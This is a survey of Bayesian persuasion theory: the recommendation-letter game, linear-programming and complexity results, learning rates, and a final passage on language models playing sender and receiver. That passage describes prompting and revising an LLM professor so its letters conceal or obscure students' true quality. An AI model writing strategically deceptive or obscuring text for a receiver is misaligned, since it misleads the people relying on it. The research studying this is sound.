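# Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion and language models as persuaders

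## The persuasion game and a worked example

Bayesian persuasion is a model in economic theory of how one party, the sender, can influence the decision of another, the receiver, by controlling what the receiver learns. The sender has access to a fact that matters to both of them. The receiver does not know that fact, and makes a choice that affects them both. The sender cannot pay the receiver or make the decision itself, and the receiver knows how the sender chooses what to reveal and draws the right conclusions. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, found that the sender can often still gain from persuasion under these conditions. Computer scientists later studied how to calculate the sender's best policy, which is the "algorithmic" part of the subject. More recently, researchers have put large language models in the two roles.

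The sender and receiver start with the same prior, which gives the probability of each possible state (the fact that the receiver does not know). Before learning the state, the sender commits to a signaling scheme, a rule that gives the probability of sending each signal in each state. The receiver knows this rule. The state is then drawn at random from the prior, and the scheme produces a signal. After seeing the signal, the receiver uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior, then takes the action with the highest expected payoff for itself under that posterior. Both players' payoffs depend on the action and the state. If two actions tie for the receiver, the model assumes that it takes the one the sender prefers.

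### The recommendation letter

Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. In *Algorithmic Information Structure Design* (2017), Dughmi recast it as a game about recommendation letters. Later papers reused that version, including *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), in which language models write the letters.

A professor writes to an employer about graduating students. One third of the students are strong and two thirds are weak, but only the professor knows which are which. The employer gets +1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for hiring a weak one and 0 for not hiring. The professor gets +1 for every hire, strong or weak.

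If the professor stays silent, the employer expects a payoff of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 from hiring a student, so it hires nobody and both players get 0. If the professor reports every student's quality truthfully, the employer hires only the strong third, and each player gets an average of 1/3 per student.

The professor can do better by recommending every strong student and each weak student with probability *q*. Out of 300 students, 100 are strong, so about 100 + 200*q* arrive with a recommendation. Hiring all of them brings the employer 100 − 200*q*, and hiring none brings 0. The employer therefore follows the recommendation only if 100 − 200*q* ≥ 0, so *q* can be at most 1/2. This is the obedience constraint, which requires that a receiver who hears a recommendation do at least as well by following it as by doing anything else. The constraint must also hold for students without a recommendation,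 and it easily does, because all of them are weak.

The professor wants *q* to be as large as possible and so sets it to one half. Failing to recommend a strong student would never help, since it would lose a hire and also reduce the number of weak students the professor could get hired. The employer now hires 200 of the 300 students, gaining 100 from the strong students and losing 100 from the weak.

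| Scheme | Share of students who get a job | Professor's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, or recommending everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Recommend all the strong and half the weak | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The employer knows that only a third of the students are strong and that half of those with a recommendation are weak. It still hires two thirds of the pool, because its expected payoff from hiring a recommended student is no worse than from not hiring. Compared with full disclosure, each extra hire moves one unit of payoff from the employer to the professor, leaving the employer no better off than it would be without the letters. The professor's persuasion gain, meaning the rise in payoff over what the receiver would do on the prior alone, is 2/3.

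At exactly one half the employer is indifferent, so the result depends on the assumption that ties are broken in the sender's favor. This assumption matters little. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyzes the same game with a professor who recommends weak students with probability 1/2 − ε. The employer then strictly prefers to hire, the professor gets 2/3 − 2ε/3, and the employer gets 2ε/3.

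The one-third prior doesn't matter much either. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) gives the solution for any share *p* of strong students up to one half: recommend weak students with probability *p*/(1 − *p*). The share of students hired is then 2*p*, twice the share who are strong. Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example fits the same formula. When 30 percent of defendants are guilty, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates 3/7 of the innocent, and the judge convicts 60 percent of the time. She reaches the right verdict in 70 percent of cases, the same as if she acquitted everyone.

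Sreenivas and Larson also checked whether simple learning programs find this solution without knowing the theory. Their professor chose among a grid of schemes by trial and error over 200,000 interactions, and their employer learned in the same way when to hire. The professor settled on two schemes. One was to recommend all the strong students and 45 percent of the weak, which is close to the theoretical optimum. The other was to recommend none of the strong and 55 percent of the weak. This is the same scheme with the labels swapped, because a signal's meaning in this model depends only on the scheme, and the absence of a recommendation now marks all the strong students and 45 percent of the weak. Average payoffs were 0.54 for the professor and 0.06 for the employer, compared with 2/3 and 0 in theory, so the learners found roughly the right scheme but did not get its full value.

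### The general program

A professor gains nothing by replacing a yes or a no with several grades of praise. Suppose "outstanding" and "very good" both lead the employer to hire, and the professor replaces them with the single word "hire". The employer's expected gain from hiring after the merged signal is a weighted average of its expected gains after the two old ones. Neither of those was negative, so the average is not negative either, and the employer still hires the same students. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, in general, the sender never needs more signals than the receiver has actions, and each signal can serve as a recommendation to take one action.

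That turns the sender's problem into a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Dughmi and Xu (2016) start from this program in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*. In it, μ(θ) is the prior probability of state θ, and *s*(θ,*a*) and *r*(θ,*a*) are the sender's and receiver's payoffs when the receiver takes action *a* in that state. The unknowns are the values φ(θ,*a*), the probability that the scheme recommends *a* in state θ.

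```
maximize     Σ over θ and a:  μ(θ) · φ(θ,a) · s(θ,a)

subject to   Σ over θ:  μ(θ) · φ(θ,a) · [r(θ,a) − r(θ,a′)] ≥ 0


for all actions a and a′
             Σ over a:  φ(θ,a) = 1        for every state θ
             φ(θ,a) ≥ 0                   for every θ and a
```

The top line is the sender's expected payoff if the receiver follows every recommendation. The next line is the obedience constraint, which ensures that a receiver who is told to take action *a* can't gain by switching to any alternative *a*′, with states weighted by how likely they are to have produced that recommendation. Dividing these weights by the total probability of the recommendation would give the posterior, but that number is positive, so leaving it out does not change the sign. The last two lines make φ a probability distribution over recommendations in each state.

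The letter game has four unknowns. The obedience constraint for "hire" is 1/3 · φ(strong, hire) − 2/3 · φ(weak, hire) ≥ 0, which is the same bound of one half as before. A program of this size is easy to solve by hand. But the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of actions, and the program then becomes too large to write down.

### What a scheme can do to beliefs

We can also describe the problem in terms of the receiver's beliefs. After a recommendation, the employer thinks the student is strong with probability 1/2. Without one, that probability is 0. Two thirds of students get a recommendation and one third do not, so the average posterior is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, which is the prior. This property, called Bayes plausibility, holds for every scheme when the receiver updates correctly, so the professor can spread out the employer's beliefs but cannot raise their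 average.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the converse also holds, so some scheme produces any given distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior. The sender therefore chooses the best way to split the prior into posteriors. In the letter game, the professor's payoff is 0 if the employer's belief that a student is strong is below 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The best split leaves the employer with a belief of 0 about some students and exactly 1/2 about the rest. On a graph of payoff against belief, the straight line joining those two points has height 2/3 at the prior of 1/3, and this is the professor's expected payoff. In general, the sender's best payoff is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that never dips below the payoff curve (its "concave closure"). Revealing nothing is best if the payoff curve is concave, and full disclosure is best if it is convex.

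The picture also shows why the employer gains nothing. An employer who rejects a student is certain that the student is weak, and one who hires is indifferent between hiring and rejecting. If the employer strictly preferred to hire, the professor could have got more weak students hired. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that optimal schemes have these two features quite generally.

### Commitment, and doing without it

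The professor's scheme works only because the professor is committed to it in advance. A professor who could depart from the announced odds would recommend every weak student too, since the professor gets 1 if the student is hired and 0 otherwise. The employer foresees this, learns nothing from the letter and hires nobody. Economists call this version of the game cheap talk, because the sender cannot commit to a scheme and can send any message in any state without the message itself affecting the sender's payoff. The professor's payoff drops from 2/3 to 0. The employer's payoff stays the same, because the employer gained nothing from the original scheme.

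The model assumes that the sender can commit in advance to a rule for sending signals. Few professors publish the odds at which they recommend weak students, but Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples of senders who are bound in some way. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favors the accused, schools set grading policies before they see the grades, and major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. For automated senders, Dughmi suggests that the operator could publish the source code and let receivers check it against the signals over time. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain, so the payoff with commitment is an upper bound even when the sender cannot commit.

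The clinical-trial case is weaker than it looks because results are often reported late or not at all. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites a count of 4,209 trials that were required to report results to the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019, of which only about 41 percent reported within the one-year limit.

Another common reply is that reputation can replace commitment, because a professor who writes letters every year has reason to stay believable. But Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, found that patience fully substitutes for commitment only if later receivers can monitor the sender perfectly and the optimal scheme involves no randomizing within a state. The letter scheme doesn't meet the second condition, because the professor flips a coin to decide whether to recommend each weak student. An employer who ends up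 with a weak hire cannot tell whether the coin came up that way or the professor cheated.

The outcome depends heavily on what the record shows. According to the published version of *Persuasion for the long run*, a fully public record often forces receivers to punish the sender occasionally, which reduces payoffs, even when they observe accuracy perfectly. A record that shows only coarse summary statistics, as many websites do, can support the Bayesian persuasion outcome without this loss. Reputation arguments in general still call for caution, because Vong (2026) shows in *The fragility of reputation effects* that a vanishingly small amount of mistaken skepticism about whether the long-lived player is committed can eliminate the benefit of a reputation.

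*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) replaces the sender's promises with evidence that the sender cannot forge. The sender runs tests in private and shows the receiver any subset of the results. The receiver does not know how many tests the sender could run. The paper proves that some equilibrium still gives the sender the full commitment payoff if two conditions hold. The sender must always be able to run at least one test, and the receiver must have a "punishing" response, one that the sender likes no better, in any state, than the actions in the optimal scheme. The second condition always holds when the sender, like the professor, cares only about the receiver's action.

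The construction carries over easily to the letter game. Suppose the professor does not know a student's quality at first and can set either one exam or two, with equal odds, and the employer does not know which. The professor uses an exam that every strong student passes and that 38 percent of weak students pass, sets it as often as possible, and shows a pass if there is one. A weak student then passes at least once 38 percent of the time with one exam and 62 percent with two, so half the time overall. The employer allows for the hidden retakes, concludes that a student with a pass is strong with probability 1/2, and hires. The exam has to be stricter than the original scheme to make up for the professor's freedom to hide results.

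This equilibrium is sensitive to whether the sender always has a test. Arieli and Stewart consider the case where the sender may not have one, and their condition implies that in the letter game, any positive chance of this prevents the sender from getting the commitment payoff. If silence led to a job, every professor whose student failed the exam would keep quiet, so silence cannot lead to a job. But then a strong student whose professor could not set an exam goes without a job, whereas the optimal scheme places every strong student.

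Dai and colleagues study a sender who publicly commits to one test but may secretly run more and show only the results that help. If the receiver knows how many extra tests are possible, the sender can keep the commitment payoff by running that many meaningless tests and disclosing them all, which proves that nothing is hidden. The sender loses that payoff in every equilibrium when the receiver is uncertain enough about the number of extra tests and the optimal scheme leaves the receiver with a belief at which the sender would gain by proving the true state. In their example, the receiver has three actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender, and takes the higher ones as it grows more confident that the state is good. When the good state is initially unlikely, the optimal scheme makes the receiver just confident enough to choose the middle action. The sender is then tempted to run one more test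 and reveal the result only if it is good, which raises the payoff from 2 to 3. A receiver who expects this treats the absence of a further result as evidence that the state is bad, so the sender can no longer count on the middle action.

The letter game avoids this problem because the professor can't get a better action than hiring. Dai and colleagues note that the sender can still get the commitment payoff in the prosecutor's example, which has the same structure. Their finding conflicts less with Arieli and Stewart's than it first appears to. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem allows the receiver to disbelieve even conclusive evidence if it arrives unexpectedly, which deters the sender from running the extra test. When they require the receiver to accept such evidence, their condition for a sender who cares only about the action is the same as the one Dai and colleagues use. Even where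 the sender can still get the commitment payoff, only some equilibria give it. Dai and colleagues show that if the receiver puts no upper limit on the number of hidden tests, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything.

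## Theorems on computing and learning the best signaling scheme

The linear program for the sender's best scheme becomes too large to write down when each state describes many separate options. If an investor chooses among *n* stocks and each stock can be one of *m* types, there are *m*ⁿ states. With 20 stocks and three possible types, there are about 3.5 billion states, and the program has 20 unknowns for each.

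However, the sender needs only a procedure that takes the state that occurred and returns a recommendation, not the whole scheme written out. Dughmi and Xu asked when such a procedure can run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Their answer depends on how the payoffs of the different actions are related and on what the sender knows about the prior. Their analysis, like the rest of this theory, treats signals as labels and doesn't address how hard it is to find persuasive wording.

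### An adviser with two stocks

In Dughmi and Xu's example, a financial adviser recommends one of two stocks to an investor. Each stock is independently low, moderate or high, with equal probability. The investor cares about short-term returns, which are 0 for a low stock, 1 + ε for a moderate one and 2 for a high one, where ε is a small positive number. The adviser cares about long-term returns, which are 1 for a moderate stock and 0 for the others.

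If the adviser stays silent, the investor picks a moderate stock with probability 1/3. Full disclosure does no better for the adviser, because the investor then buys a high stock whenever there is one, and buys a moderate stock only if neither is high and at least one is moderate, which has probability 4/9 − 1/9 = 1/3.

The best scheme recommends the moderate stock when there is exactly one, and otherwise picks a stock by coin flip. At least one stock is moderate with probability 5/9. In those cases an investor who follows the advice always gets a moderate stock, so the adviser's payoff is 5/9.

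To check obedience, suppose the adviser recommends the first stock. If a coin flip decided the recommendation, the two stocks are equally good on average. Otherwise, the first stock is moderate and pays 1 + ε, while the second is equally likely to be low or high and pays 1 on average. The investor can't tell which case applies, but following the advice is at least as good in both. Averaged over both cases, the recommended stock pays 1 + 5ε/9 and the other pays 1 + ε/9. The investor would have averaged about 1.44 under full disclosure, so the adviser gains at the investor's expense.

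### Identical, independent actions

The two stocks are independent and have the same odds, and Dughmi and Xu give an exact polynomial-time method for all games of this kind. Because the stocks are interchangeable, an optimal scheme remains optimal when they swap names, and a random mixture of all the renamed versions is also optimal. That mixture treats every stock alike, so the method can consider only schemes that do so without making the sender worse off. Two short lists describe such a scheme. One gives the probability, for each type, that a particular stock is of that type and is recommended. The other gives the probability that the stock is of that type and a particular other stock is recommended. For 20 stocks with three possible types, the lists hold six numbers in total.

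The hard part is knowing which lists a real scheme can produce. Dughmi and Xu noticed the same question in auctions of a single item, with stocks as the bidders and the recommendation as the item. Border's theorem, from auction theory, answers it by requiring that, for any set of types, the probability that the winner's type is in the set not exceed the probability that at least one bidder's type is. In the adviser's game, therefore, the recommended stock can be moderate at most 5/9 of the time. The number of such conditions grows exponentially with the number of types, but a computer can quickly find one that a proposed list violates, which is all that the ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, requires.

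Dughmi and Xu also give a simpler scheme that labels each stock HIGH or LOW without comparing it to the others. The scheme ignores Border's conditions and solves the small linear program that remains. It uses the solution to set the labels, so that each stock is HIGH with probability 1/*n*. The investor buys a HIGH stock if there is one. At least one stock is HIGH with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which is always more than 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent. The sender gets at least that share of the optimal payoff, provided payoffs are never negative. In the adviser's game, the scheme labels every moderate stock HIGH, along with a quarter of the others. There is a HIGH stock three quarters of the time, and a HIGH stock is moderate two thirds of the time, so the adviser gets 1/2, which is 90 percent of the optimum.

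Separate labels work here because the investor buys only one stock and can ignore the LOW ones. *Persuasion by Parts* (Jia, Wang and Xu, 2026) shows that they do worse when the receiver cares about a total. Suppose a project has two independent parts, each worth 1 or −2 with equal probability, and a board approves it if the expected total is at least 0. A sender who sees both parts can win approval 3/4 of the time by sending the same signal in every state except the one where both parts are bad. With a separate signal for each part, the sender can win approval at most 3/5 of the time. In general, if a sender can win approval with probability *V* using joint signals, they can win it with probability at least *V*²/36 using separate signals, however many parts there are. It may be possible to improve the constant 1/36, but not the exponent 2.

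### Independent actions that differ

Dughmi and Xu prove that computing the sender's optimal expected payoff is #P-hard when the stocks are independent but each has its own odds and payoffs. The method used for identical stocks no longer works, even though Border's theorem extends to auctions with bidders who differ. The class #P ("sharp P") consists of counting problems, such as counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula. A fast algorithm for a #P-hard problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem in the class. Counting solutions also reveals whether there are any, so #P-hard problems are at least as hard as the better-known NP-complete ones.

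The proof starts from the Khintchine constant of a list of numbers, which other researchers had already shown to be #P-hard to compute. This constant is the average absolute value of the numbers' sum when each number is given a random plus or minus sign. For the numbers 1 and 2, the absolute value is 3 half the time and 1 half the time, so the constant is 2. For *n* numbers, there are 2ⁿ sign patterns to average over.

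Dughmi and Xu then consider schemes that observe *n* random signs and send one of two signals, each half the time. Tables of how the signs and signals go together form a geometric object called the Khintchine polytope. Computing the constant amounts to finding the best point in this polytope, because the best scheme reports whether the total is positive. A known result in optimization shows that finding the best point is about as hard as testing whether a given point lies inside, so the remaining step is to turn that test into a persuasion game.

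Their game has *n* risky actions, where the sender loses whatever the receiver gains, and a safe action that gives the receiver nothing and the sender a tiny reward. The sender never wants to help the receiver choose among the risky actions, so two signals are enough. Dughmi and Xu choose the payoffs so that the sender's optimum reaches a threshold exactly when the given point lies inside the polytope. Anyone who could compute the optimum could therefore test whether a point is in the polytope, and so compute the constant.

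This rules out a fast way to compute the exact value of the best scheme, unless #P problems can be solved quickly. Dughmi and Xu leave open whether a fast procedure could still give the right recommendation in each state without computing that value. They also leave open whether separate signals still get a good share of the optimum when the actions differ. Jia and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Mirzavand Boroujeni, Iyer and Cooper that answers this second question for one kind of game, in which a sender persuades a receiver to join one of *n* independent service locations. Separate signals again secure a share of 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ.

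### A prior known only through samples

In the most general case, the payoffs of different actions can be correlated in any way, and the sender can only draw sample states from the prior. Dughmi and Xu's algorithm for this case handles one state at a time:

1. Take the state that has actually occurred.
2. Draw *K* − 1 more states from the prior, and put the true state at a random place among them.
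3. Solve the linear program as if these *K* states were the whole prior and equally likely. Relax obedience, so that a recommended action may be worse for the receiver than its best action by up to ε.
4. Send the recommendation that the solution gives for the true state.

The true state is drawn from the same prior as the others in the list, so the process is equivalent to drawing all *K* states first and then choosing the true one at random. Recommendations that are obedient to within ε on the list are therefore obedient to within ε in the real game.

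The list must also be long enough for its best scheme to be nearly as good as the real one. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the proof uses

```
K = (256 n² / ε⁴) · ln(4n / ε)
```

for *n* actions. Two actions and an error of 0.1 require about 45 million samples, and halving the error raises this to about 830 million. The number does not depend on how many states there are, which is the method's great advantage, but the proof's guarantee is expensive even for tiny games.

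The result is approximate in two ways: the sender may fall short of its optimum by ε, and the receiver may lose up to ε by obeying. Dughmi and Xu prove that no algorithm with a fixed limit on its samples can avoid either compromise. A variant of the letter game shows why the receiver may have to accept a loss. Suppose the employer gains 1 from a strong student and loses 0.001 from a weak one, and one student in 1,001 is strong. The professor can then recommend everyone, because the gain from one strong student offsets the losses from a thousand weak ones. But if there are no strong students, the employer should never follow a recommendation. A professor who has seen a hundred students, all weak, cannot tell these situations apart. To guarantee obedience in both, the professor must recommend none of the weak students, which gives up almost the entire payoff in the first situation. For any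 larger fixed sample, the same problem arises if strong students are rarer and the loss from a weak one is smaller. The problem disappears if the employer will accept an expected loss of 0.001.

Dughmi and Xu also construct games with three actions and three states in which no fixed number of samples is enough to achieve the exact optimum, even if the receiver tolerates any given loss below 1/4.

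### Several receivers

With several receivers, both the sender's best payoff and the difficulty of computing a good scheme can depend on whether signals are private or public. *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) studies receivers who each choose yes or no, unaffected by one another's choices, and a sender who always prefers more yeses. With private signals, the sender can compute an optimal scheme in polynomial time if its payoff depends only on how many receivers choose yes. If each extra yes is worth less than the one before, it can get about 63 percent of the optimum, minus an arbitrarily small error. With a single public signal, guaranteeing any fixed share of the optimum is NP-hard, even if the sender's payoff is a sum over the receivers. The best public scheme can also be worse than the best private one by a factor that grows as a power of the size of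 the problem.

Public signals can still be powerful in small games. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) uses an example in which a candidate holds one of three equally likely positions, and each of three voters likes a different one. A voter gets 1 from voting for the candidate if the candidate holds the position they like, −1 if the candidate holds another, and −1/4 from voting for the opponent. The candidate gets no votes if the sender reveals nothing, and one vote if the sender reveals the position. But if the sender announces one position that the candidate does *not* hold, the two voters who like the other positions each expect 0 from voting for the candidate, which is better than −1/4, so the candidate always gets a majority.

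Finding such schemes in large elections is hard even with relaxed obedience. Assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems, Castiglioni and colleagues prove that the time required grows at least roughly as *n*^(log *n*), which is faster than any polynomial. They also give an algorithm that matches this bound. Private signals also lose some of their advantage when receivers belong to a communication hierarchy. *Designing Information in a Forest* (2026) proves that, for hierarchies given by general directed graphs, the sender cannot efficiently compute its optimal payoff to arbitrary accuracy unless P = NP, even when that payoff treats all receivers alike and takes only three values.

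### Learning the prior from past states

A sender who cannot sample from the prior in advance may still learn it by playing many rounds. Theorists measure how well the sender learns by regret, the total payoff the sender loses over *T* rounds compared with using the best scheme from the start. If regret grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per round approaches zero as *T* grows. The receivers in these models take the best action for the current round and don't try to mislead the sender.

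In *Learning to Persuade on the Fly* (Zu, Iyer and Xu, 2021), neither side knows the prior, but the sender knows the receiver's payoffs and sees the state in each round. The sender's algorithm keeps a set of priors consistent with the state frequencies observed so far. It uses the scheme with the highest expected payoff for the sender under those frequencies, among the schemes that would be obedient under every prior in the set. Suppose a third of the students so far were strong, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 37 percent. The professor must allow for 30 percent, and so recommends 43 percent of the weak students instead of 50 percent.

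This margin of error shrinks roughly as 1/√*t* after *t* rounds, and losses of that size add up to about √*T* over *T* rounds. With high probability, the regret is at most of order √(*T* log *T*). Zu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can beat order √*T*, even if the obedience requirement is loosened. The upper bound requires that no state be too rare and that each action be the receiver's best choice over a wide enough range of beliefs. Receivers who don't know the prior can't check in advance whether recommendations are obedient, but Zu and colleagues argue that a platform should still make obedient recommendations, because users may judge them afterwards.

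Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Information Design*, study a receiver who makes several decisions in sequence within each round. They prove that a sender who doesn't know the prior cannot keep its recommendations obedient in every round with high probability. Their algorithm instead limits the receiver's total loss from following the recommendations. If the sender sees the outcomes of all random events, both sides' regret over *T* rounds is of order √*T*.

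### Inferring the receiver's threshold from its actions

The sender can learn much faster if the receivers know the prior, because their actions then reveal it. In *Information Design with Unknown Prior*, Li and Lin (2024) study a sender who knows the receivers' payoffs but not the prior, and who doesn't need to see any states.

Suppose 30 percent of students are strong, and the employer knows this but the professor does not. The professor announces a scheme that recommends every strong student and a share *q* of the weak. The employer follows the recommendation if *q* is at most 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The professor first tries 0.5, and the employer refuses. The employer then hires at 0.25 and 0.375 but refuses at 0.4375. The threshold therefore lies between 0.375 and 0.4375, and each further test halves the range. Ten tests narrow it to a width of about 0.001. By comparison, a professor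 who counted strong students among 1,000 would typically misjudge their share by about 1.4 percentage points.

About log *T* tests narrow the range to 1/*T*, and the remaining loss over all rounds is then at most a constant. Li and Lin extend this search to any finite number of states and actions, with regret of order log *T*. They also leave a margin for error in the final scheme, because a nearly indifferent receiver may switch actions if the estimated prior is slightly off. With two actions, the sender has only one number to find, as in the letter game, and a coarse search followed by smaller steps cuts the regret to order log log *T*. Li and Lin prove that neither rate can be improved. The method relies on receivers who know the prior exactly and never make mistakes, since one wrong answer can send the search into the wrong half of the range.

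### Unknown payoffs and outside information

*Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the sender knows neither the prior nor the receiver's payoffs, but sees the state and the receiver's action in each round. The receiver's response to a signal depends only on how likely the scheme is to send that signal in each state, so the sender can test different combinations of these probabilities. The algorithm first estimates the prior to rule out combinations that would produce their signal too rarely to be worth testing. It then finds the exact boundaries at which the receiver switches actions and solves a linear program for a nearly optimal scheme.

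The regret grows as √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors, but with a very large multiplier. Part of that multiplier is the number of ways to choose *d* items from *d* + *n*, where *d* is the number of states and *n* the number of actions. With ten of each, this is 184,756. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that the √*T* and some exponential dependence on the size of the game are unavoidable. In their hardest games, the best scheme relies on an action that the receiver takes at only one of exponentially many candidate beliefs, and the sender has to search for that belief. Knowing the prior does not remove the exponential dependence. A sender can therefore learn to persuade a receiver it knows nothing about in a small game, but may need an impractical number of rounds in a large one.

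Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, study a sender who knows the prior and all the payoffs. The receiver chooses between two actions and also gets information from a source the sender cannot see. Suppose the employer interviews every student, and 80 percent of strong students and 40 percent of weak ones pass. If a recommendation leaves the employer less than 1/3 sure that a student is strong, it hires nobody. Between 1/3 and 3/4, it hires the recommended students who also pass the interview, and at 3/4 or above it hires every recommended student. So hiring rises in two jumps as the professor makes the recommendation more informative. The professor can learn the interview's pass rates from the size of the first jump, measured separately for strong and weak students.

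The algorithm finds such jumps by repeated halving, but it must estimate hiring rates at each step instead of observing a single yes or no. Its regret is of order *T*^(3/4), again ignoring logarithmic factors, under assumptions that include a known minimum margin between the receiver's possible responses. The number of learning rounds grows polynomially with the number of states and outside signals, but computing the final scheme takes exponential time. Vurankaya and Topcu don't know whether a faster computation or a lower rate of regret is possible.

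| Work | What the sender does not know | What it learns from | Order of regret, without logarithmic factors for the last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zu and colleagues | Prior, which the receiver does not know either | States | √(*T* log *T*) |
| Li and Lin | Prior | Actions | log *T*, or log log *T* with two actions |
| Bacchiocchi and colleagues | Prior and receiver's payoffs | States and actions | √*T*, times a factor exponential in the size of the game |
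| Vurankaya and Topcu | Receiver's outside information | States and actions | *T*^(3/4) |

Over a million rounds, log *T* is about 14, √*T* is 1,000 and *T*^(3/4) is about 32,000, though the constants that these rates omit can matter just as much. The fast rate in Li and Lin's model is consistent with the √*T* lower bounds because those bounds apply when actions do not reveal the prior. Zu and colleagues' receivers don't know the prior, so the sender learns nothing new from their actions. Bacchiocchi and colleagues' receiver acts on the prior, but its choices depend on each state's probability multiplied by the receiver's stakes in that state. A likely state with low stakes can therefore lead to the same actions as an unlikely one with high stakes. A sender who doesn't know the stakes has to estimate the probabilities by counting how often each state occurs, which is much slower.

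## Solving persuasion games in natural language

In the theory so far, a signal is only a label. Real letters contain facts and wording, and the sender has to find text that produces the intended belief.

### Choosing which facts to report

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, studies how a sender selects facts to persuade a receiver. The sender has a list of true facts and wants the receiver to believe some claim with at least a given probability. The problem is to determine whether revealing some subset of the facts would achieve this. The sender knows what the receiver would conclude from any subset. The receiver updates correctly on the facts it hears but ignores how they were selected. In Bayesian persuasion, by contrast, the receiver knows the sender's scheme and allows for it.

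Choosing which facts to disclose is hard because the effect of one fact can depend on the others. Suppose six of ten students are strong. Two of the strong students left college early and founded a company, and the other four did neither. Of the four weak students, two left college early but didn't found a company, and two founded a company but didn't leave early. An employer who hears only that a student left college early will lower its estimate that the student is strong from 3/5 to 1/2. Hearing only about the company has the same effect. But an employer who hears both facts is certain that the student is strong. A professor who judged each fact separately would therefore leave out both. Considering every combination is difficult because 30 facts have more than a billion subsets.

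Wojtowicz concludes that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed set of facts works, but no fast method can find one in every case unless P = NP. The original proof was wrong because it relied on the case where the sender wants the receiver to be certain. Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, shows that this case is easy. True facts can only rule out possibilities, so if any subset produces certainty, the full list does too.

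Grastien gives a new proof for thresholds below certainty. In this construction, each fact rules out some possibilities in which the claim is false, but also some in which it is true. The sender must rule out every removable possibility of the first kind and as few as possible of the second. This amounts to the exact cover problem, an NP-complete problem of choosing sets that together contain every item exactly once.

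The result concerns the worst case, and Wojtowicz points out that cherry-picking is easy in some cases, such as when each fact is a measurement and the claim is about the average. Wojtowicz also suggests that people adopt arguments from others that they could have built themselves from public information partly because finding an argument is harder than checking it. The result doesn't cover how facts are worded, because the model represents each fact only as a set of possibilities.

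### Turning the letter game into text

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* keeps the sender and receiver but replaces the states and signals with text. In its letter game, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B writes a profile of each student, including grades, projects and internships. The same model then plays both the professor, who reads the profile and writes a letter, and the employer, who reads the letter and decides whether to hire. The professor's prompt describes a self-interested player who may conceal, confuse or give false information. The employer's prompt includes a warning about this and an instruction to decide using Bayes' rule.

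The model's weights never change. A player's strategy is a short part of its prompt that sets a style, such as "Tone: Positive", and a player can use several styles with different probabilities. The search for good strategies works as follows:

1. Start with one prompt for each player.
2. Play sample games with every pair of prompts and estimate the average payoffs.
3. Solve the small game that these payoffs define, which gives each player a mixture of prompts.
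4. For each player, ask a language model for prompts that do better against the other player's mixture. The model sees the best earlier attempts with their scores.
5. Add the new prompts to the pool, and repeat until neither player has anything new to add.

To imitate commitment, the method copies the professor's style instructions and their probabilities into the employer's prompt. The employer still learns less than the theory assumes, because knowing that the professor writes in a positive tone 30 percent of the time doesn't reveal how often a weak student gets a positive letter. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* instead drops the assumption of prior commitment and has the persuader explain its information scheme during the conversation. Under the theory, that explanation would be cheap talk unless something bound the persuader to it.

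The method turns the obedience constraint into a penalty on the sender's payoff, which applies when the receiver would gain by acting differently. Calculating the penalty exactly would require summing over every possible profile, so the method estimates it from the current profile and one alternative action. A language model picks that action by predicting what the receiver will do.

The theory is about recommendations, so comparing the letters with it requires deciding whether each letter recommends the student. A model scores how strongly each letter supports the student, from 0 to 1, and the method rounds the score to 0 or 1. A second setting uses the letters as written, without this step. Models with alignment training, which teaches them to be helpful and honest, had difficulty writing strategically vague letters. The researchers therefore had another model grade how well each letter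 obscured the truth, and had the sender revise it three times.

### What the models learned

The 2025 version of the paper tests the letter game, the courtroom game and a game about speeding. In the speeding game, police can patrol two of three miles of road, and they make announcements about where the patrols are before drivers decide where to speed. The version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, lists diplomacy with press, in which players exchange messages, instead of the courtroom game.

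The 2025 experiments average results over 20 random seeds and compare them with the theoretical optimum and an earlier reinforcement learning method. A lie means describing a weak student as strong, an innocent defendant as guilty or an empty road as patrolled. Honesty means correctly describing a strong student, a guilty defendant or a patrolled road. A sender can therefore be perfectly honest by this measure and still lie often. For example, the optimal professor has an honesty rate of 1 and a lying rate of 1/2, and the optimal prosecutor has rates of 1 and 3/7.

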